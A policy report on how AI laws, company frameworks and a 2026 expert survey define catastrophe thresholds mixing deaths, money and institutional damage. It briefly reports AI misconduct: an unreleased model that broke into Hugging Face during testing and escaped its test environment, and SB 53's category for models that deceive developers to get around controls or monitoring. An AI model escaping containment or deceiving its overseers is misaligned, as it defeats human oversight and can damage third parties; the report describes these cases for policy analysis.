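# How to define a catastrophe threshold that mixes deaths, money and institutional damage

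## What is a catastrophe threshold?

A catastrophe threshold is the level of harm at or above which an outcome counts as catastrophic. Emergency planners use these thresholds to separate the worst disasters from lesser ones, and lawmakers, companies and researchers now apply them to risks from artificial intelligence (AI). For example, under California's SB 53 (September 2025), a law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property.

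Other sources set the threshold much higher. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register sets it at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of economic damage, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, sets it at more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion. The survey's threshold is 20,000 times California's for deaths and 100 times California's for money. A statement such as "this risk has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe" therefore means little unless the reader knows which threshold it uses.

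### The parts of a threshold

California's threshold combines several choices, and changing any one of them changes which events qualify. It counts two kinds of harm separately, people and property, which this report calls harm dimensions. Deaths and serious injuries share one count, so 51 serious injuries meet the threshold just as 51 deaths do. The threshold has no dimension for institutional damage, meaning lasting harm to elections, courts, rights, public administration or the division of political power. If a faction used an AI system to rig a national election without killing anyone or destroying property, the event would fall outside the definition. The US emergency agency FEMA includes severe disruption of "government functions" in its definition of a catastrophic incident, which the Frontier Model Forum quotes, but sets no numerical threshold for it.

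Each dimension needs a level, and nothing about AI requires the level for casualties to be 50 people. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of the same bill gives the figure as more than 100. The word "or" between the two levels makes this an either-or threshold, which an event passes by exceeding the level on any one dimension. So 51 serious injuries with no property damage would pass the threshold, but exactly 50 deaths together with exactly $1 billion of damage would not.

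California applies its threshold to each incident separately. The alternative is to add up harm over many incidents, which can greatly change how often the threshold is exceeded. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), a paper for insurance mathematicians, simulates ten years with ten losses in each. With a threshold of 2,000 (the losses have no currency), the largest single loss exceeds it in one of the ten years, while the year's total exceeds it in nine. The difference is this large because the simulation has many losses every year. The paper finds little difference between the two measures for the deadliest US hurricanes, which seldom strike twice in a year.

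Some AI harms resemble the simulation more than the hurricanes. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of escalation criteria, rules for deciding whether an incident deserves an international response, to ten AI incidents. In one, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The paper suggests that a single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, and the pattern across millions of images 4 or 5. A rule that scores each incident separately would miss the pattern. EU rules on digital resilience in finance already require firms to group incidents that share a root cause.

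SB 53 sets no time period or geographic area for the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that older industries usually specify both. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators measure it per reactor-year. US nuclear rules cover the risk to individuals within 1 mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. For AI, the paper considers a period of 12 months, which would fit the business year, but notes that a plot to develop a biological weapon may take several years and so fall outside it. It also suggests that the area may have to be the whole world, since AI companies sell their services globally.

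A catastrophe threshold also needs a test for whether a model caused the harm. California's law covers harm to which a model would "materially contribute". A weaker test, used in other areas of law, is the but-for test, which is whether the harm would have happened without the model. Koessler and colleagues think this test may be too wide in practice, because an AI system may contribute marginally to a very large number of harms. One remedy they describe is to count only direct effects, which would include an attack by a malicious user but exclude harm to workers displaced by AI. For psychological harm from long use of chatbots, Gomez and colleagues found that the but-for test could not be applied at the level of a single conversation.

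### Severity, probability and exceedance probability

Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. A catastrophe threshold is a point on the severity scale and doesn't specify a probability. Exceedance probability combines severity and likelihood. It is the chance that harm exceeds a given level within a stated period. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* works through a small invented example using a one-year period.

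| Hurricane | Chance in a year | Loss if it strikes | Chance of a loss at least this large | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 5 | 0.3% | 15,000,000 | 0.3% | 45,000 |
| Category 4 | 0.6% | 8,000,000 | 0.9% | 48,000 |
| Category 3 | 1.1% | 5,000,000 | 2.0% | 55,000 |
| Category 2 | 3.0% | 3,000,000 | 4.9% | 90,000 |
| Category 1 | 4.0% | 1,000,000 | 8.7% | 40,000 |

Suppose that a loss of 5 million or more counts as a catastrophe. Three kinds of hurricane would cause one. The chance that none of them strikes in a given year is 0.997 × 0.994 × 0.989, or about 0.980, so the exceedance probability is 2.0 percent, roughly one year in fifty. If the threshold drops to 3 million, the exceedance probability rises to 4.9 percent. Two analysts who agree on every row of the table can therefore report quite different chances of catastrophe if they set different thresholds.

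The expected losses in the last column add up to 278,000 a year. Categories 1 and 2 fall below the 5 million threshold but account for 47 percent of that total. Above the threshold, losses of 5 million and 15 million both count simply as catastrophes. Ranking risks by their chance of passing a threshold therefore leaves out the smaller losses and the differences in size among the larger ones, but it gives a clear view of the rare, large events.

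### Thresholds on harm, on risk and on capability

A level of harm, such as 50 deaths, works as a limit only if it also specifies how probable that harm may become. Koessler and colleagues use the term risk threshold for a limit on likelihood and severity together. In their template, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, where X is the level of harm and adding Y makes it a risk threshold. The UK nuclear industry uses a risk threshold under which a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

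For accidents that could kill many people at once, regulators often use an F/N diagram, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents causing N or more deaths against N. It uses the same exceedance idea and adds boundaries between tolerable and intolerable regions. Because these boundaries limit the frequency for every number of deaths, regulators don't have to choose a single point at which catastrophe begins. SB 53 falls between a pure harm threshold and a risk threshold because it covers "foreseeable and material" risks of exceeding its harm levels but doesn't specify a probability.

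A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Developers check this with tests called model evaluations. Capability is only a proxy for risk, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. (Some laws use an even less direct proxy, the amount of computation used in training, as a first filter.) But the results of capability tests are much less uncertain than estimates of risk, because there are few past AI incidents to learn from. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

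Companies follow a similar sequence. The Frontier Model Forum describes a capability threshold that triggers closer assessment and stronger safeguards, then a second threshold for the risk that remains once those safeguards are in place. This reasoning starts with the level of harm. If a developer worries about events with 50 deaths, rather than only those with 1,000, it may have to treat weaker capabilities as dangerous.

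### Three uses of a threshold

People use catastrophe thresholds to trigger a legal duty or a halt, to classify past incidents, and to define what forecasters estimate. The same level rarely suits all three uses.

Anyone under a legal duty that depends on a threshold must be able to tell quickly whether an event has crossed it. California's thresholds of fifty people and $1 billion make this relatively easy. Gomez and colleagues contrast them with the EU AI Act's reference to infringements of fundamental-rights obligations, which a developer can hardly check in its own data. But precise thresholds exclude harms that fall below them. The paper's example is a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but meets neither of California's thresholds.

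Timing is a worse problem, because a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon, or discover that a thief has copied the model, and never see the deaths that follow. For such cases, Gomez and colleagues favour triggers that do not wait for harm, modelled on the international health rules that require a country to report even one case of smallpox. The case for an early trigger is stronger when the consequence is a halt, since a halt called after fifty deaths comes too late to prevent them. A mandatory threshold also does not have to catch everything. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, considers voluntary channels and near-miss reports alongside mandatory reporting.

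A scale for sorting past incidents needs several levels, with enough events in each. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) proposes levels that rise from AI incidents to serious AI incidents to AI disasters. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a tool that uses a language model to rate the severity of incidents in news reports across ten categories of harm. A public tracker built on this work, presented in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, covers 1,600 incidents on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A threshold of 1 million deaths would not help sort these incidents, because all of them would fall below it.

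*Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (2024), a study of power cuts, lets the utility choose what counts as a "large" event, provided that enough past events exceed that level to give a reasonable estimate of how likely such events are. Ratings near a threshold need some caution. Mylius found in early spot-checks that the tool might differ from a human rater by one or two points on about a fifth of incidents, more often in the qualitative categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since reported that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

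Forecasters can work with a threshold far beyond anything on record, as long as they all have the same kind of event in mind. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about the five years to late 2030, and the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as usual. If the survey had used California's lower thresholds, the estimates should have been higher for every risk, because an event is always at least as likely to pass a lower threshold as a higher one. Many estimates would probably have been close to 100 percent, which would have made the risks hard to rank. The survey's threshold would not work as a trigger for incident reports, because a developer would not have to report anything until a million people had died.

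### Deaths, money and institutions on one scale

Putting 50 people and $1 billion in the same definition treats them as alike for one purpose. Sociologists call this commensuration, which *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines as comparing different entities according to a common metric. It often happens implicitly. Mylius expressly declines to assert that a severity level means the same thing in different categories of harm. Yet the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker lets users select all incidents that pass a chosen level in any category, which treats the levels as equivalent.

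Keeping the categories apart also has a drawback. When Gomez and colleagues applied the numerical descriptions on their severity scale, the Grok images reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, yet they suggest a 4 or 5 for the pattern as a whole. Their scale cannot add harm in one category to harm in another. They acknowledge that any such scale favours harms that are easy to quantify, such as casualties and property damage, over harms that are diffuse or build up slowly.

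The three kinds of harm differ in how well they can be measured. Investigators can count deaths, even if they argue over the cause. Financial losses have a unit but usually have to be estimated, and engineers often express other consequences in money too, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes. Institutional damage has no agreed unit, so people who write thresholds describe it in words. In their survey, Saeri and colleagues describe the catastrophic level of institutional damage as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" and place it beside 1 million deaths. They acknowledge in their notes that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths, and no agreed measurement could settle which is right.

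## Where do AI laws and companies set the threshold?

In the United States, AI laws share a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. California adopted it in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed in 2026. Companies' own policies differ more. OpenAI applies two levels at once, one with at least 40 times as many deaths as the other. The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of harm than the American laws but gives no figures for how large the harm must be.

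| Date | Law, bill or policy | People | Money | What the threshold is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | EU AI Act | No number for systemic risk; one death makes a serious incident | No number | Duties on the most capable models; incident reports |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk |
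| April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Choosing which capabilities to track |
| August 2025 | xAI, Risk Management Framework | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | Safeguards against misuse |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Published safety frameworks; incident reports |
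| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act, as first signed | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | A ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk |
| March 2026 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Published safety frameworks; incident reports |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | Compliance with Californian and EU rules |
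| June 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | As in California, with yearly outside audits |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft federal bill | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Limits when the government may block a model |

### How 50 people became the usual figure

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill defined "critical harm" partly as "mass casualties" but didn't specify a number. It set a threshold of $500 million for damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and from models that commit serious crimes with little human oversight. The definition also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, so a court could have extended it to harms the bill didn't list.

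In 2025 the usual death threshold was 100. xAI's risk framework, published that August, used more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also used more than 100 deaths, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set the threshold at 100 or more when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. By then California had enacted SB 53 with a lower one. Large developers such as xAI now have to assess risks at California's threshold, whatever threshold their own policies use.

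New York then copied California in amendments to its RAISE Act, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a law firm's comparison of the two versions, reports that the casualty threshold fell from 100 or more to more than 50, so an incident with 60 deaths now counts as catastrophic where before it did not. But the amendments also removed a ban on deploying any model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", dropped a yearly independent audit, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Comparing only the casualty thresholds would therefore give the wrong idea of which version is stricter.

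The Illinois legislature sent SB 315 to the governor on June 26, 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the bill's definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. From January 2028, the Illinois law also requires large developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year, the kind of audit that New York dropped.

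None of this explains why the figure is 50. The findings at the start of SB 53 list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers, which roughly match the kinds of conduct the law covers, but they give no reason for either number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, describes the thresholds as a compromise between people worried about AI, who want them lower, and industry, which wants them higher. A compromise would be consistent with the figure having changed while the bill was before the legislature, but it doesn't explain why the bargaining stopped at 50. Since New York and Illinois copied California's wording, the agreement among the three states is weak evidence that 50 is a good level.

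California's yearly review of the law will probably not revisit the levels set for deaths and damage. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Those definitions do not include "catastrophic risk", so the levels for deaths and damage stay fixed until the legislature amends them, while the department can propose a new level of computing power each year as models grow.

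### The California definition, clause by clause

Many later texts borrow SB 53's definition, so its details matter beyond California. The definition covers "a foreseeable and material risk" arising from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. It therefore applies to more than public release, including when thieves copy a model from a company's servers or when only the company's staff use it. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments for internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

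The model must be a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. Smaller models fall outside the definition, however many people they harm. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

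Next come the test of material contribution and the two harm levels. The law defines property as "tangible or intangible", which leaves open how much of the cost of a cyberattack would count toward the $1 billion. Finally, the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
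- It carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

In the first case, a person does the harm and the model only advises, while in the second the model has to act by itself. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to attack a payment network and causes $2 billion of damage. The event would qualify if the model ran the attack unsupervised, but it seems not to qualify if gang members directed each step, even though the damage is the same and the model may have been just as necessary.

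The list of conduct also excludes most accidents. If a frontier model running a chemical plant misread a sensor and released a gas that killed 80 workers, the accident would probably fall outside the definition, even though the death toll is well above 50. The model did not help with a weapon or escape anyone's control, and its mistake would probably not be murder or assault if a human operator had made it. Even if the law counted institutional damage as a harm, a rigged election would usually be excluded too, because election fraud is not among the listed crimes.

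Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The law leaves out risks from information that people could already find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model. It also leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially.

SB 53 sets much lower thresholds for some incident reports. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering them. Only one kind, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, depends on the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Two others require only one death or bodily injury, if it results from a loss of control over the model or from unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The fourth requires no injury. It covers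 a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

So California has a high threshold for planning and a low one for some kinds of warning sign, which leaves a gap between them. If a model escapes and causes $300 million of damage but hurts nobody, its developer has to report the escape only if the model also used the kind of deception just described.

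### The European definitions

Article 3 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, covers more kinds of harm but sets no minimum number of people or amount of money. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

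The same article defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of several outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death meets this threshold, so it is a threshold for reporting incidents and is far below what people ordinarily call a catastrophe. Its purpose is closer to that of California's critical safety incidents than to that of the 50-person level.

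The European wording can cover institutional damage that the American laws leave out. If an AI system illegally removed thousands of citizens from a voting register, that would probably count as a serious incident because of the effect on their rights, even without any deaths or property damage. But lawyers can easily disagree about whether an effect on society is significant, and the Act sets no number to settle the question. The Act does use a number to decide which developers have these duties. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

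### Two levels at OpenAI

OpenAI has to work with both the American and the European definitions, and it also has its own. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide how to handle dangerous capabilities, addresses "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Unlike the California legislature, OpenAI gives a reason for its choice. It set the threshold high so that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and it says its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

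OpenAI tracks a capability under this policy only if it meets five conditions, one of which is severity. There must also be a plausible path from the capability to the harm and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be one that people could not already cause without frontier AI, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. This last condition would rule out many harms that develop slowly, as much institutional damage does, even if they eventually became very large.

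OpenAI's second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, exists to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. OpenAI explains that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently because it reflects the company's own evolving practice and may go beyond what the law requires. The newer policy's summary of the threshold leaves out serious injuries, which California's SB 53 counts, so an attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 45 would meet the California definition but not OpenAI's summary. The omission probably has little legal effect, since OpenAI also commits to managing catastrophic risks as California defines them.

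If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the older policy's threshold is at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money. Despite this gap, the two policies treat nearly the same biological and chemical capabilities as dangerous. In the *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level when it meaningfully helps a novice (someone with only basic technical training) create known biological or chemical threats. The middle tier of the *Frontier Governance Framework* has almost exactly the same description. The highest tiers of the two policies also match, both for these weapons and for cyberattacks.

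A likely reason is that descriptions of capability are too coarse to distinguish a model that could help cause 50 deaths from one that could help cause 5,000. A novice who can make a known pathogen might kill a few people or a great many, depending on the pathogen, the place and the public health response. For weapons of this kind, setting the threshold at 50 deaths rather than 5,000 may therefore make little difference to when safeguards begin. The choice could matter more for threats whose size is easier to predict, such as theft from a single company.

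The higher of OpenAI's two levels may soon change. The company announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to two events. OpenAI had found that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the policy's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and an unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI still used the old policy in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, to classify Astra as its first model at the Critical level. The classification depended on whether the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and did not require an estimate of whether thousands of people would die.

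Other companies have been less exact. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars as an example of catastrophe, similar in scale to OpenAI's. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gave no figures and described catastrophic outcomes as large in scale, devastating and possibly irreversible. The 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework refers to "severe harm" without a number. This can make the company's conclusions hard to check. In 2026, external reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) had to supply their own definition of severe harm.

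### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. California's thresholds determine which risks a developer must plan for and disclose. The draft also uses them to limit when the federal government may stop a model's release or use. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, exceed one of the two thresholds, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

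According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), an independent evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C. No other federal agency could suspend the model. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

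These conditions make the same numbers much harder to meet. Suppose evaluators find that a model could help someone shut down a region's hospital computers. Estimated deaths might range from 5 to 500, depending on how long the systems stayed down and how many patients the hospitals could move. A developer planning under SB 53 can include this scenario in its risk assessment without proving any particular figure. A department seeking a blocking order would have to defend its estimate to a judge before any attack had happened, and show that the danger is imminent. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports a further condition, that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. Mowshowitz called the requirements an "absurdly high bar".

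TechSpot mocked the cut-off, remarking that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths apparently isn't a problem. The same objection applies to any either-or threshold, but it is stronger against the draft than against SB 53. The government couldn't use the draft's blocking power against a risk just below its threshold, whereas under SB 53 such a risk may only be missing from a published framework.

The quality of the evidence would matter a great deal, and critics found the draft weak on this too. Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, partly because it would set standards for evaluators.

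Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics in a public post, which Mowshowitz quotes. He wrote that the threshold was "pulled directly from existing standards in California law", that it would not absolve companies of liability, and that it would not restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

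The first point explains where the numbers came from but doesn't show that they suit their new purpose. The point about other tools is only partly convincing. Lawsuits, export controls and national security powers would remain available. But according to Hashim, the draft would bar other federal agencies from suspending a model, and would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending one on grounds of catastrophic risk. If a model seemed likely to kill 30 people, the victims' families could sue afterwards, but officials would have few ways to stop the model beforehand unless national security law applied.

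Mowshowitz agrees that the threshold is too high and thinks it always was. He thinks the politics have changed because incidents such as the Hugging Face breach now give the public real examples to argue from. That breach shows how an incident can meet one part of the definition without meeting the other. A model that breaks out of its test environment has evaded control, so it meets the conduct test, but officials would still have to connect it to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage before they could ask for an order.

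He also rejects Cimino's comparison with workplace and chemical safety, where courts can act quickly in an emergency. Some mistakes with advanced AI may be impossible to undo, so he would let the government take a model down before arguing the case in court. Officials could use such a power, or the threat of it, against companies they dislike. Mowshowitz takes that danger seriously, and Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that has already been the target of "a capricious executive branch". The disagreement is mostly about whether it would be worse to halt a safe model or leave a dangerous one running. Someone who fears the second more has reason to lower the threshold, but the burden of proof probably matters more. Cutting the threshold from 50 people to 20 would change little if the department still had to prove that the danger was imminent.

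By October 20, Anthropic had promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, but it had offered only "continued dialogue" on the thresholds.

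## How did a 2026 survey of 272 experts define catastrophe?

In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, an outcome was catastrophic if it reached the top level for any one of ten kinds of harm. The levels of 1 million deaths and $100 billion apply to only some of these harms, and others, such as damage to democratic norms, have no number. How the team worded the levels and how the experts interpreted them therefore affect the finding that 18 of 24 AI risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030.

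### How the survey worked

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other experts' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. The experts came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions on AI risk. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine worked at companies that develop the most advanced models.

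The 24 risks came from an existing classification, the MIT AI Risk Repository. They range from discrimination and loss of privacy to cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varies from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, asked them how likely each level was "to occur from [Risk Name] over the next 5 years". An expert who thought a risk would probably cause $50 million of damage, but might kill millions of people, could put 90 points on the third level and 10 on the fifth. A single rating would have hidden that small chance of a very bad outcome.

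The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their current practices and add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team kept the second description short because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have skewed the answers. It accepts that experts may have imagined different policies as a result.

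### Five levels and ten kinds of harm

The experts worked from a rubric, a grid that describes each level for each kind of harm. These are its entries for deaths, financial loss and democratic norms, slightly shortened:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Less than $10,000 | Minor violations at most, such as slight irregularities |
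| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression and undermining of democratic institutions |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover |
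| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The other seven columns cover infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment (discrimination), human and civil rights, and privacy. Examples at the top level include several countries losing power at once and a state placing its whole population under surveillance.

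The levels are much wider for deaths than for money. "Severe" runs from about 100 deaths to 1 million, a ten-thousandfold range, but its financial range is only a hundredfold. An attack that kills 150 people is therefore in the same level as a pandemic that kills 900,000. The two parts of California's threshold also fall in different levels, since 50 deaths would be "substantial" and $1 billion of damage would be "severe".

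If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts were instructed to use the highest level that any of them reached. A risk is therefore "catastrophic" if it meets any one of the ten criteria in the top row, and different types of harm are never added together. Suppose an AI-assisted attack kills 900,000 people, destroys $9 billion of property and allows a general to seize power in one country. Each of these harms is "severe", so the event is too. A cyberattack that costs businesses $100 billion and kills nobody is "catastrophic".

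The rule also makes the results harder to interpret. Experts gave points to levels of harm, not to kinds of harm, so two experts who both gave catastrophe a 15 percent chance may have had different events in mind, such as mass death, financial loss or dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that some experts may have concentrated on financial harm because it was easy to quantify.

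### Where the scale came from

The ten kinds of harm come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out a framework for recording harm from AI, based partly on CSET's experience of annotating about 100 incidents. It divides harm into tangible, which an outsider can observe and verify, and intangible, which usually cannot be observed directly. It suggests five categories of each, which match the survey's ten columns.

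The framework had no severity levels. Hoffmann and Frase left severity and spread to later versions and said that work on measuring them was continuing, "in particular for intangible harm". Annotators had identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more about whether intangible harm had occurred at all. In one case, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might call that an inconvenience, while others might say the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

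The survey's levels come from Mylius, who wrote criteria for five levels in each of CSET's ten categories for his incident-rating tool, with numbers where he could. He meant them only for comparisons within a category, but the survey's instruction to use the highest level requires comparisons across categories. An expert who expects a level 4 financial loss and level 5 damage to democracy has to report level 5, which makes sense only if level 5 in one category is worse than level 4 in another.

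Both sources also began with incidents that had already happened, few of which were close to catastrophic. CSET chose its intangible categories because its annotators kept finding them in incident reports. Hoffmann and Frase said the list was incomplete and named psychological harm as one omission. This omission mattered when Gomez and colleagues later applied MIT's version of the scale to psychological harm among chatbot users. OpenAI had reported that about 500,000 people a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT. Like the Grok images, the case never reached level 4, partly because distress and emotional dependence did not match any of the scale's descriptions.

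The survey used the original ten categories from MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation. None of the ten suited one of the survey's 24 risks, the mistreatment of AI systems that might have feelings. The team told experts to adapt the category on human and civil rights, but many found this difficult, and the team left that risk out of its main charts.

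### What the experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by mean severity, the average severity level weighted by the points experts gave each level. The table shows the five highest-ranked risks. The interval is for the chance of catastrophe, not mean severity.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
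| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

Two risks with the same mean severity can have very different chances of catastrophe. If experts put half their points on "substantial" and half on "severe", the mean is 3.5 and the chance of catastrophe is zero. If they spread their points equally over "minor", "substantial", "severe" and "catastrophic", the mean is still 3.5, but the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent. The mean also gives every step between levels the same weight, even though the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" can mean hundreds of thousands more deaths and the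 step from "negligible" to "minor" means worse injuries.

The table omits AI misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals, because it was not among the top five risks by mean severity. Experts nevertheless gave it about a 17 percent chance of catastrophe, which is higher than the figure for false information.

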